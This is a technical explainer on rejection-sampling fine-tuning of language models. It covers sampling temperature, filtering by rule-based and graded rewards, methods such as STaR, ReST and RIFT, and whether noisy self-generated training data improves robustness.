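# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a rule-based graded reward, and whether its noisy data makes language models more robust

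## Fine-tuning on a model's own answers, and what "noise" and "robustness" can mean

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model further on answers it wrote itself. The model answers each prompt several times, a program (the checker) scores the answers by fixed rules, and the answers that score above a cut-off go into the data for another round of training. Other authors use RFT to mean reinforcement fine-tuning, a different method.

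Fine-tuning on a model's own answers is appealing partly because it saves the cost of having people write them. The data contains more mistakes than hand-checked data, but some hold that these mistakes help, making a model more robust than clean, curated examples would. Curated examples are ones that people or a stronger model wrote, checked or selected with care. "Noise" and "robust" can each mean several things, so the claim could hold for some combinations of meanings and not others.

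### How a model assigns probabilities to text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, works through a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given "The quick brown fox", the network outputs 32,000 raw scores, known as logits, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

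$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'})}$$

A well-trained model gives a large share to "jumps". The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Multiplying many probabilities quickly gives a very small number. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely at every step, Patel's nine-word sentence would have a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-41}$. In practice, people therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

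To write an answer, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Temperature, written $T$, controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by $T$ before applying softmax. This is equivalent to the formula in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they sum to 1. For example, if the only two possible tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these stay the same at $T = 1$, become 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and become 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so every attempt at a prompt gives the same answer.

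RFT needs varied answers to each prompt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common temperatures for this kind of sampling, with 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. But more varied sampling is also less reliable. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes that even at $T = 1$, sampling occasionally picks a very improbable token, and the text can degenerate from there. Many programs therefore exclude the least probable tokens before sampling. The best temperature also varies with the problem. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) found that questions become less likely to share an efficient temperature as they get harder, though this likelihood falls slowly, and that a single well-tuned temperature usually performs nearly as well as the best possible mixture of temperatures.

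Sampling at a higher temperature tends to produce both more varied answers and more wrong ones, so a gain from it does not show that the wrong answers helped.

### What supervised fine-tuning optimises

The training step in RFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example answers. With $S$ examples, each a prompt $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$ of $T_i$ tokens, the quantity to minimise is

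$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

This is the average negative log-likelihood, the same loss used in a model's original training on bulk text. Patel derives it by taking the logarithm of the product above and flipping the sign. The sum here covers only the answer's tokens, which is an option when the model should learn to answer questions but doesn't need to learn to write them.

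The formula has no term for correctness. The checker influences learning only by deciding which answers enter the sum, so if a kept answer contains a false step, training raises the probability of that step exactly as it does for a true one. Developers can also exclude parts of a kept answer from the loss. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a software-repair agent only on runs whose patches passed the tests, and leaving out of the loss every turn in those runs that had triggered a formatting error, so that the model would not learn to imitate those turns.

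The loss also measures how close an example already is to what the model would write. A model's own samples tend to start with a low loss because the model assigns them high probability. A human expert's solution, with different phrasing and bigger jumps between steps, may start much higher. Perplexity, a common measure of this closeness, is the exponential of the average loss per token. According to *RIFT* (2026), RFT has an advantage because self-generated data matches the model's own output distribution, whereas a mismatch between the model and ordinary SFT data can degrade performance.

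### Rejection sampling, strict and loose

The name "rejection sampling" comes from statistics. John von Neumann's *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (1961, first printed in 1951) describes a way to make random numbers follow a chosen density $f$ on the interval from 0 to 1. He scales $f$ by a factor $a$ so that $a f(x)$ never exceeds 1, draws two uniform random numbers $X$ and $Y$, and keeps $X$ only if $Y \le a f(X)$. Each candidate is kept with probability $a f(X)$, so the kept values follow $f$ exactly. In the general version in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Acceptance rejection method*, the candidates come from any convenient distribution whose scaled density $h$ lies on or above $f$, and each is kept with probability $f(X)/h(X)$.

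The same note gives a small example of the idea. You can get fair results from a biased coin by tossing it twice, discarding the pair if the tosses match, and otherwise taking the first toss. The results are perfectly fair because the rule for discarding is exact, but the method discards at least half the pairs on average.

Some filtering of language-model output is rejection sampling in this strict sense. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, give the example of drawing strings from a model and rejecting any that are not valid JSON, a structured data format. The survivors follow

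$$q(y) \propto \begin{cases} p_\theta(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is valid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If we replace "valid" with "accepted by the checker", the formula also describes the simplest form of RFT, where the score is pass or fail and every passing answer goes into the training data. Mistakes the checker can't detect therefore stay in the data in proportion to how often the model makes them. So the noise in RFT data consists of mistakes the model tends to make, which is quite different from random corruption.

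Usage in the field is mostly looser. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, point out that work on learning from human feedback usually means something else by "rejection sampling": generate a batch of answers, score them with a reward model (a network that predicts human ratings), and keep the best one or the best few. They show that this is a limiting case of a proper statistical procedure, in which an answer with reward $r$ survives with probability

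$$\exp\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. The constant $\beta$ expresses distrust of the reward. When it is very large every answer survives, and as it approaches zero only the top answer does. At $\beta = 0.5$, the default in their experiments, an answer half a point below the best gets through about 37% of the time. RFT has no such lottery, and a score on the wrong side of the cut-off means certain rejection. Lambert spells out the analogy behind the name: the current model is the distribution one can sample from, the reward model is the filter, and the target is "high-quality completions". Nobody can write down a density for that target, so the guarantee that von Neumann's survivors enjoy does not carry over.

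### Where the noise comes from

Partly wrong answers enter the data when the checker gives partial credit. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) includes a reward component equal to the fraction of grid positions the model predicts correctly. The study used it for reinforcement learning, but in rejection-sampling fine-tuning that keeps every answer scoring above zero, an answer with six of nine positions right would score 0.67 and become a training example with its three errors.

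Other wrong answers look entirely right to the checker. These false positives are common where the checker compares only the final result and ignores the trace, the written reasoning before it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested the link between the two in grade-school mathematics, using synthetic problems whose traces a program could verify in full. Even there a correct answer did not reliably certify a valid trace. The most striking case involved models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems. They still answered 82% of familiar-type problems correctly and never produced a single valid trace, so a checker that looked only at answers would have kept 82% of their output. (The models may have done useful computation internally, which the experiment did not measure.)

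Partial credit and false positives create target noise, meaning errors in the text that the model learns to produce. Errors in the prompts are input noise. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the two by corrupting 20% to 40% of the training examples for three models. Overall, wrong targets hurt performance most and flawed inputs had little effect. On question answering, the small model Qwen2-0.5B scored 68.0 after training on clean data, 49.7 when 40% of the answers were replaced by answers to other questions, and 69.6 when 40% of the inputs had typing errors. Wrong targets didn't always lower scores, however. Llama-2 gained a point on sentiment classification with 30% of labels flipped, then lost nine at 40%.

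RFT by itself adds no noise to the inputs, because sampling leaves the prompts unchanged. Favorable results with typos in prompts are therefore weak evidence for RFT, whose errors are in the answers. Results with randomly swapped answers are also weak evidence, because a random swap is a much cruder error than a plausible wrong answer that the model wrote and a checker accepted.

### What robustness can mean

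A training method can be called robust if the model learns well despite bad examples. *RobustFT* (2024) uses the word this way. It tests models at noise rates from 30% to 70%, finds that plain fine-tuning on noisy responses substantially degrades performance, and proposes to detect and remove the noise. In this sense of robustness, noise is purely harmful, and the only question is how much harm it does.

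Two experiments that compared equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered data differ on whether filtering helps. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a model fine-tuned on 1,181 unfiltered examples of its own work on long tasks averaged 0.205 across several benchmarks, worse than before training. With the same number of filtered examples, it averaged 0.421, better than before training. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), which trained models to judge other models' answers, compared 9,000 rationales with verified verdicts against 9,000 without that filter, and kept the unfiltered set because performance did not suffer. Long tasks leave more room for an error to compound, which may explain some of the difference. The share of examples that were wrong may also contribute.

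Robustness can also mean handling corrupted prompts after training. The corruption may be a garbled instruction or, as in *Lost in the Noise* (2026), distracting material such as irrelevant documents and old chat histories. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) found that training on perturbed instructions often helped models handle perturbed instructions later, and sometimes helped on clean ones. One 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.6% on an unaltered reasoning benchmark after training with 75% of its instructions perturbed. Exceptions included a 72-billion-parameter model that handled mildly perturbed prompts best when trained on clean instructions.

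*Physics of Language Models* (2023) gives the best intuitive support for the idea that training on errors can teach a model to recover from them. Models that saw grammar mistakes during their initial training were better at continuing correctly from a corrupted opening, even when only a tenth of the training data was faulty. However, the experiment used artificial grammars and initial training rather than fine-tuning, and accuracy after a corrupted opening was high only at low sampling temperatures.

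Robustness can also mean performance on problems that differ in kind or difficulty from those in training. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Minds Think Alike*, found that fine-tuning on text from a language model reduced the usual loss of ability outside the training domain. They looked for the reason in the text's token perplexity, which is lower when the text is closer to what the model being fine-tuned would produce.

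Evidence that a model is robust in one of these senses does not show that it is robust in another. A model that has learned to read past typos has no obvious advantage on harder kinds of mathematics problems, and a model unharmed by faulty training data has not necessarily benefited from it. To support the claim that RFT's noisy data improves robustness, models trained on it must outperform models trained on curated data, on either corrupted prompts or unfamiliar problems.

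### Rival explanations for a gain

Even a real gain might owe nothing to the errors. Four other things tend to arrive with self-generated data:

- More data: sampling repeatedly from the model yields, as Patel notes, additional question-answer pairs at little human effort.
- More variety: when *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) credits "noisy but diverse" data with balanced performance across tasks, the diversity could be doing all the work.
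- Closeness to the model: *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces with wrong final answers can teach better than correct human-written ones, and attributes this to their resemblance to the model's own output.
- Learned formatting: the software-repair agent rose from about 11% to 20% of tasks solved after RFT, and badly formatted commands had been its main problem at the start.

The formatting explanation is the easiest to test, because one can reward format alone and measure the improvement. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) did so for reinforcement learning, and training on entirely wrong data did no better than the format reward. The effect of data selection is harder to isolate. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) recorded its hypotheses before any training run, including that mixing easy and hard prompts would help both RFT and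 reinforcement learning. Filtering by score also changes that mixture, because easy prompts produce more passing answers, so two datasets of equal size can differ in prompt difficulty as well as in errors.

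## The training loop, step by step

RFT alternates between generating data and training on it. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave the procedure its usual name and a simple form. They applied it to GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 grade-school word problems with worked solutions (the seed data):

1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on the seed data, so that it can write step-by-step solutions.
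2. Sample $k$ answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model.
3. Score every answer with the checker. Here the final number had to match the known one, and every calculation had to hold when Python recomputed it.
4. Discard the answers that fall below the cut-off.
5. Remove duplicates.
6. Merge the kept samples with the seed data.
7. Fine-tune on the merged set, starting again from the pre-trained model.

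Many versions then return to step 2 with the new model. If $D$ is the seed data, $y_{ij}$ the $j$-th answer to prompt $x_i$, $r$ the score and $\tau$ the cut-off, the merged set before removing duplicates is

$$D' = D \cup \{(x_i, y_{ij}) : r(x_i, y_{ij}) > \tau\}$$

With $k = 100$, the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B wrote 53 correct answers per question on average, but only about five distinct solutions per question remained after step 5.

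### From STaR to ReST-EM

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues used this loop in *STaR* (2022), before it was called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They started with only a few worked examples in the prompt, ten in most experiments, rather than a seed set of worked solutions. The model answered each problem once, always choosing the most likely token. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next round's data.

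STaR also gave the model a second try at the problems it failed, this time with the correct answer as a hint. If the new reasoning reached that answer, STaR added it to the training data without the hint. Hints sped up learning on arithmetic, but they weaken the check, because a model given the answer can reach it by bad reasoning. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, saw a substantial increase in false positives when they tried hints in preliminary experiments. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, turned hints off for mathematics because they lowered performance.

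*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, April 2023) replaced the pass mark with a ranking. The model wrote several answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored them, and only the best answer to each prompt went into the training data. This keeps hard prompts in the data, but when all the answers to a prompt are bad, the least bad one still becomes a training target.

Yuan and colleagues followed in August with a single round, in which they drew many more samples per prompt and removed duplicates. They concluded that the gain depends more on the number of distinct solution paths in the data than on the number of samples.

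*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine et al., 2023), published the same month, splits the loop in two for machine translation. A "Grow" step samples a large dataset, and several "Improve" steps then train on the samples whose reward is above a cut-off, which rises with each step. Sampling takes the most compute, so the method reuses each dataset for several rounds of training. The seed translations stay in the training data to stop the model from drifting. Each Improve step continues from the previous model at a lower learning rate, because the rising cut-off leaves less data each time and models quickly overfit small datasets.

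In December 2023, Singh and colleagues simplified this into ReST-EM, named after expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that also alternates between two steps. Their checker gave only 0 or 1, so raising the cut-off would have changed nothing. They also dropped the human-written solutions and restarted training from the base model every round.

| Method | Answers kept | Human solutions in the mix | Each round starts from | Rounds |
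|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, Zelikman and colleagues | Those with the correct final answer | No | Original model | Until gains stop |
| RAFT, Dong and colleagues | The best one per prompt | No | Current model | About 10 to 18 |
| RFT, Yuan and colleagues | Correct ones with distinct equations | Yes | Pre-trained model | One |
| ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues | Those above a rising cut-off | Yes | Previous model | One or two Grow steps |
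| ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues | Up to 10 correct ones per prompt | No | Base model | Up to three |

### Choosing the settings

The number of samples and the temperature together determine how varied the data is. Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and varied $k$, the number of samples per question, from 1 to 100. For LLaMA-7B, the number of distinct solutions per question rose from 1.17 at $k = 1$ to 2.20 at $k = 12$ and 5.25 at $k = 100$ (the count evidently includes the original solution). Going from 12 samples to 100 took about eight times as much sampling and yielded 2.4 times as many distinct solutions.

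A stronger model did not produce more varied data. The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA got an average of 89 out of 100 answers right per question, but these contained only 2.78 distinct solutions, and training on them did not improve the model. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 gave slightly fewer correct answers but 4.77 distinct solutions. Pooling samples from four smaller models gave 12.84.

Drawing more samples can also offset the drop in average quality at a higher temperature. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, the best of eight answers from the starting model had an average reward of 3.41 at temperature 0.7 and 2.48 at temperature 1.0. Taking the best of 32 at temperature 1.0 raised the average to 3.43.

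To find duplicates, Yuan and colleagues compared the list of equations in each solution and kept one solution for each distinct list. They treated $3+4=7$ and $4+3=7$ as different so the model could learn that order doesn't matter. Removing duplicates made training much faster and gave similar accuracy to keeping them all, with higher accuracy for three of four models.

Removing duplicates can also make the data noisier. Suppose the model writes the same sound solution 50 times and one flawed solution that happens to reach the right number. Before deduplication, one in 51 of the kept answers is flawed. Afterwards, one in two is, because deduplication gives rare solutions, good or bad, as much weight as common ones.

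Some published methods restart from the base model each round, while others continue training the current model. Zelikman and colleagues restarted to avoid overfitting, and Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on programming problems. Both gave similar results on APPS, which supplied the training problems, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark. Restarting also discards the previous round's weights, so a mistake learned in one round can reach the next only through the sampled data.

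More rounds help up to a point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Singh and colleagues compared repeated rounds with a single round that sampled three times as many solutions per problem. The single large round reached 40.3% accuracy, against 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. These differences are small and come from single training runs, so they are only modest evidence for repeating the loop. On APPS, the second round lowered test performance even though training performance kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH.

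### Use in 2025 and 2026

RFT is now usually one stage in a longer pipeline. Koh and colleagues point to such a stage in the training of two 2025 reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. Lambert treats rejection sampling as a core post-training method and gives it its own chapter.

RFT can transfer what a model learned in reinforcement learning to a fresh copy. Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots with an RFT stage between two stages of reinforcement learning. The first reinforcement learning stage produces a strong reasoner. RFT then trains a new model on that reasoner's filtered answers, starting from the pre-trained checkpoint, so the samples come from a better reasoner than the model learning from them. The second reinforcement learning stage trains the new model further.

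RFT can also merge several models into one. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system in which reinforcement learning produces specialist models for different domains. RFT then trains a single model on verified answers from all of them. The report presents this as a complement to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares answers to the same prompt, because GRPO makes poor use of rare correct answers.

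*Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used RFT as a warm-up for reinforcement learning on weather questions. Its checker gave partial credit, but the RFT stage kept only answers with full credit, and at most two per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, turns and tokens. A graded checker thus doesn't have to produce noisy training data, because a strict cut-off can remove every partly correct answer. The warm-up led to the best first-stage result for a 27-billion-parameter model, but a 4-billion-parameter model did better with reinforcement learning alone.

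Some papers use the name RFT even when a different model writes the answers. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) defines the method as using samples from a teacher such as GPT-4. In *Marathoner* (2026), the large model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 computer tasks in each of three agent programs, and a 9-billion-parameter model trained on its successes. Each program yielded between 13,078 and 14,159 successful runs, or about one for every four tasks. A teacher's text may be quite unlike what the student would write, so gains from these pipelines are weak evidence about training a model on its own noisy answers.

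Another variant, *ReST-RL* (2025), filters answers by reward and uses their opening parts as starting points. The model writes new endings and is trained on them with reinforcement learning instead of imitating the filtered answers, so errors in the original endings never become training targets.

### Why easy prompts take over

If the model passes a prompt with probability $p$, then $k$ attempts yield $kp$ kept samples on average. With 32 attempts, a prompt the model passes 90% of the time yields about 29 samples, and one it passes 5% of the time yields 1.6. The easy prompt gets 18 times the weight of the hard one, even though the original data contained each once.

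*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias toward easy problems in MetaMathQA, a popular set of synthetic solutions. Part of MetaMathQA was made by sampling new answers to the original MATH training problems. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems but supplied only 10.5% of these answers, and 51.1% of its problems had none.

The bias toward easy questions also persists from round to round. Koh and colleagues found that in ten rounds on science questions, STaR trained on hard questions once or twice and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 72% of the questions in the least-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later.

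The simplest remedy is to cap the number of correct answers kept per prompt. Singh and colleagues drew 32 answers per MATH problem and 64 per APPS problem, but kept at most 10 correct ones for each. In the example above, a cap of 10 would cut the easy prompt's advantage from 18:1 to about 6:1. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) goes further and selects whole prompts. It keeps prompts where only some answers pass, adds a limited share of those where all pass, and drops those where none pass.

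A cap can't add examples for hard prompts, so Tong and colleagues had the model attempt them more often. Their "Uniform" strategy keeps sampling until every problem has 40 correct answers. "Prop2Diff" sets each problem's target in proportion to how often the model fails it, up to 192 correct answers for the hardest. Both stop at a maximum number of attempts because sampling would otherwise never end on some problems. With about 590,000 examples in each dataset, both strategies produced better models than ordinary rejection sampling.

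Koh and colleagues instead change which prompts the model attempts in each round. Their method, AdaSTaR, starts with the prompts that have waited longest and breaks ties by choosing those with the lowest success rate at the last attempt. A weak model would fail many of these, so a second rule slows the shift towards hard prompts. If the model's training accuracy in the round is $\alpha$, AdaSTaR updates the records of only a fraction $\alpha^2$ of the attempted prompts, those with the highest priority, which is a quarter of them at 50% accuracy. The rest keep their old place in the queue and soon come up again, which leaves more easy prompts in the mix while the model is weak. AdaSTaR had the best test accuracy on all six datasets and used on average 59% less training compute than the most accurate alternative.

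But harder prompts bring in more false positives. If a model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning 1% of the time on every prompt, about one in 91 kept answers has faulty reasoning on prompts where it finds a sound solution 90% of the time, but half do on prompts where it finds one only 1% of the time. Koh and colleagues checked for this effect by having GPT-4o judge the reasoning in samples of 100 kept answers. When they favoured hard prompts without the second rule, false positives rose by 9% on average across four datasets.

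Tong and colleagues' better results show that harder prompts can be worth using despite the extra noise, but not that the noise itself helped, because no comparison varied the errors while holding difficulty fixed.

### Prompts with no passing answer

A prompt adds nothing to the kept set if all of its samples fail. With $k$ samples that each pass with probability $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^k$. If the model passes a prompt 1% of the time, that chance is 72% with 32 samples and 37% with 100. When $p$ is zero, drawing more samples doesn't help.

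Sampling can leave many problems without a correct solution. Singh and colleagues had at least one correct model-written solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH training problems. In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) drew 100 samples per problem, but the solutions they kept still covered far fewer distinct problems on MATH than on GSM8K. An unsolved problem disappears from the training data in ReST-EM, but it keeps its human-written solution if the seed data stays in the mix, as in the version of Yuan and colleagues.

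The model also learns nothing from its failed answers, because the program deletes them before training. Zelikman and colleagues gave this as the reason their loop eventually stops improving, since once the model solves no new training problems, it has nothing new to learn from in the next round. Their hints were one way around this limit, a stronger teacher is another, and more attempts can also help. Tong and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics reached the correct final answer at least once on 90% of a set of MATH test problems when it had more than 100 tries at each, though some of those answers may have been lucky. With a graded reward, a lower cut-off can also bring back some unsolved prompts, but the model then trains on answers that are partly wrong.

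## What a graded reward changes

A lower cut-off also adds partly wrong answers for prompts that already have correct ones. How many it adds depends on the scoring rule and the model's strength.

### A worked example

Suppose a model must read an invoice and output a record with four fields: supplier, date, currency and total. A program compares the record with the known one. If $c$ is the number of correct fields, the reward is

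$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output cannot be parsed} \\ c/4 - 0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model answers one prompt eight times, with these results:

| Samples | Correct fields | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output cannot be parsed | −1 |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 0.5 |

Keeping every sample with a positive score leaves five, three of which contain an error. Across the five samples, 3 of 20 fields are wrong (15%), compared with 7 of 28 (25%) across all the parseable samples. Requiring full marks keeps only the two error-free samples. Partial credit therefore yields two and a half times as much data, but each extra sample has a known error.

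The checker found these errors, so they are not false positives. The model still learns the wrong date along with the right supplier unless a developer corrects the date or leaves it out of the loss.

The 15% average can also hide errors concentrated in one field, which are a worse problem. Suppose all three errors are in the date, because the invoice gives the day and month in an unusual order. Three of the five kept samples then have the wrong date. If the model made the same mistake each time, fine-tuning on these samples teaches it the wrong date more often than the right one.

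Keeping samples with partial credit increases a weak model's data by a larger factor than a strong model's, but also lets in a larger share of errors. If each of the four fields is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a sample gets full marks with probability $p^4$ and has exactly three fields right with probability $4p^3(1-p)$. Keeping both kinds multiplies the number of samples by $1 + 4(1-p)/p$. At $p = 0.9$ this gives 1.4 times as many samples, with 8% of their fields wrong. At $p = 0.5$ it gives five times as many, with 20% wrong.

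On hard tasks, a graded reward can give credit to far more answers than a pass/fail rule. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers earned any reward under a pass/fail rule, and answers scoring around 0.9 on the marking scheme earned nothing. Two graded rules gave 62.2% of answers a reward above zero. The study used reinforcement learning, but in RFT, keeping every answer with a reward above zero would yield about 20 training examples under the pass/fail rule and more than 3,700 under the graded rules.

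### Cut-offs and rankings

Plain RFT gives a kept record that scored 0.25 as much influence as one that scored 0.5. Other methods use more of the information in the score. Applied to the eight invoice samples, the main options give:

| Use of the score | Samples trained on | Wrong fields |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at full marks | 2 | None |
| Cut-off above 0 | 5 | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Rising cut-off: above 0, then above 0.25 | 5, then 2 | 3 of 28 (11%) |
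| Best of eight | 1 | None |
| Weighting by score | 5, with double weight on full marks, plus 1 to make less likely | 11% by weight |
| Conditioning on the score | All 8, each labelled with its score | 7 of 28 (25%), labelled |

A fixed cut-off is simple, but it is hard to know in advance what level will exclude poor examples and still leave enough to train on. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried cut-offs ranging from the best 60% of their examples to the best 10%, and found that results could depend heavily on the choice.

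Selecting training samples with a score cut-off can work poorly even when the cut-off is well placed. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) describes an image-generating model whose sample scores formed a high and a low cluster. A cut-off between the clusters kept 57.1% of 357,300 samples, but training on them improved on the starting model in only one of four benchmarks. Weighting samples by their scores did better on every measure. The scores came from another model rather than from fixed rules, so this is only indirect evidence about rule-based rewards.

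If the cut-off rose during training, as in the ReST method of Gulcehre and colleagues, the model would train on the full-mark invoice records twice and the three-field records once, and would finish on the cleanest data.

Keeping the best of $k$ samples, as Dong and colleagues did, could admit a record with only two correct fields if the invoice is hard. Adding a minimum score prevents this. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scored answers against weighted lists of criteria, with more than 30 criteria per question in medicine and writing. It kept the best of six answers to each question, and dropped the question if that answer scored 0.6 or less. An accepted answer could therefore miss criteria worth almost 40% of the total weight. Requiring full marks would probably have left very little data, since even a 235-billion-parameter model averaged about 0.6.

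The same study found that better-scoring data produced a better model. As the number of candidate answers per question rose from 1 to 12, the average score of the best one rose from 63.5 to 79.5, and the trained model's score on a medical benchmark rose from 43.6 to 48.8. The study kept only one answer per question, so the improvement came from data with fewer known flaws. This counts against the idea that the flaws were useful. However, GPT-5.1 wrote the candidates for the main training set and a language model judged many of the criteria, so this was not self-training with a rule-based checker.

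Graded scores can also rank unfinished answers. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave points for including key facts, supporting sentences with sources and citing only relevant sources. One version of their method wrote 16 complete answers and kept the best. Another ranked the drafts after every sentence, kept the best eight and wrote two continuations of each. On one set of questions, training a model on the second version's output instead of the first's raised the share of key facts it included from 38.0% to 40.1%, and the share of its citations that were useful from 68.5% to 74.4%. Both versions used partial credit, so the result supports scoring unfinished answers but doesn't compare partial credit with pass/fail scoring.

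### Weighting the loss by the score

*RIFT* keeps every sample and lets the reward set how strongly, and in which direction, training pushes on it. The obvious way to do this is to multiply each sample's loss by its reward:

$$L_{\text{naive}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[r \cdot \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

For positive rewards, this is weighted SFT. For negative rewards, it lowers the probability of the answer, but the logarithm has no lower bound, so the loss can keep falling without limit. For a wrong answer with $r = -0.2$, cutting its probability from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers its part of the loss from −0.46 to −1.38, while the size of the slope with respect to the probability, $|r|/p$, grows from 2 to 200. Training can therefore concentrate on making unlikely answers even less likely, and destroy what the model learned from good ones.

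*RIFT* avoids this collapse by removing the logarithm for samples with negative rewards. If $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the samples with positive and negative rewards, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RIFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\left[r \cdot \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\left[r \cdot p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The wrong answer in the example now contributes $0.2p$, which can't fall below zero, and the slope stays at 0.2 however small $p$ becomes.

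The experiments used only two reward levels, +1 for a correct final answer and −0.2 for a wrong one. The models wrote eight answers to each of several thousand mathematics problems. RFT trained only on the correct answers, so comparing it with RIFT should show what the wrong ones add. Across three models and two training sets, RIFT's average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 1.8 to 11.4 points higher than RFT's. The largest gain was for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which started at 22.5% and reached 25.6% with RFT and 37.0% with RIFT. On one training set, the advantage shrank as the share of problems with both right and wrong answers fell, which suggests that the contrast between them may help.

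But RFT also used a learning rate five times higher than RIFT's, which may account for part of the gap, particularly on a model that already had strong reasoning skills. On that model, RFT lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 37.9%, while RIFT raised it to 44.0%.

There are also reasons to doubt that the penalty had much effect. Penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 gave similar average accuracies of 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2%. If $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole answer, as the formula states, it is so small for a long solution that the penalty and its gradient almost vanish. The penalty would matter much only if the program computed it per token or averaged it over the answer's length. Running RFT at the lower learning rate would show how much the wrong answers contributed.

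RIFT uses wrong answers as examples of what not to write, whereas RFT with partial credit trains the model to imitate them. So even if wrong answers contributed a lot to RIFT's results, this would not support the claim that noisy training data makes models more robust.

### Conditioning on the score

Another approach is to put the score in the prompt. The model trains on answers of mixed quality, each with a statement of the quality it reached, and users then ask for high quality. With $g_i$ as the stated goal for example $i$, the loss is the usual one with an addition to the prompt:

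$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, g_i, y_{i,<t})$$

Earlier versions sorted answers into groups by score and gave each group its own marker. Asking for the top group produces something like the average answer in that group. Li, Dong and colleagues instead state a minimum in plain language, such as a non-toxicity score above 0.85. An answer serves as an example for every minimum it meets.

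In the invoice task, records with three correct fields would be examples of "at least three fields correct". Records with full marks would be examples of both that and "all four fields correct". Users would ask for all four, and the model would never have seen that request paired with a flawed record. The model could still learn things from the flawed records that help with that request, such as how to find the supplier.

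Li, Dong and colleagues drop every goal below the median score because keeping low goals made the results worse. With their five equal groups, this leaves roughly the best 40% of the examples, with the top fifth appearing twice.

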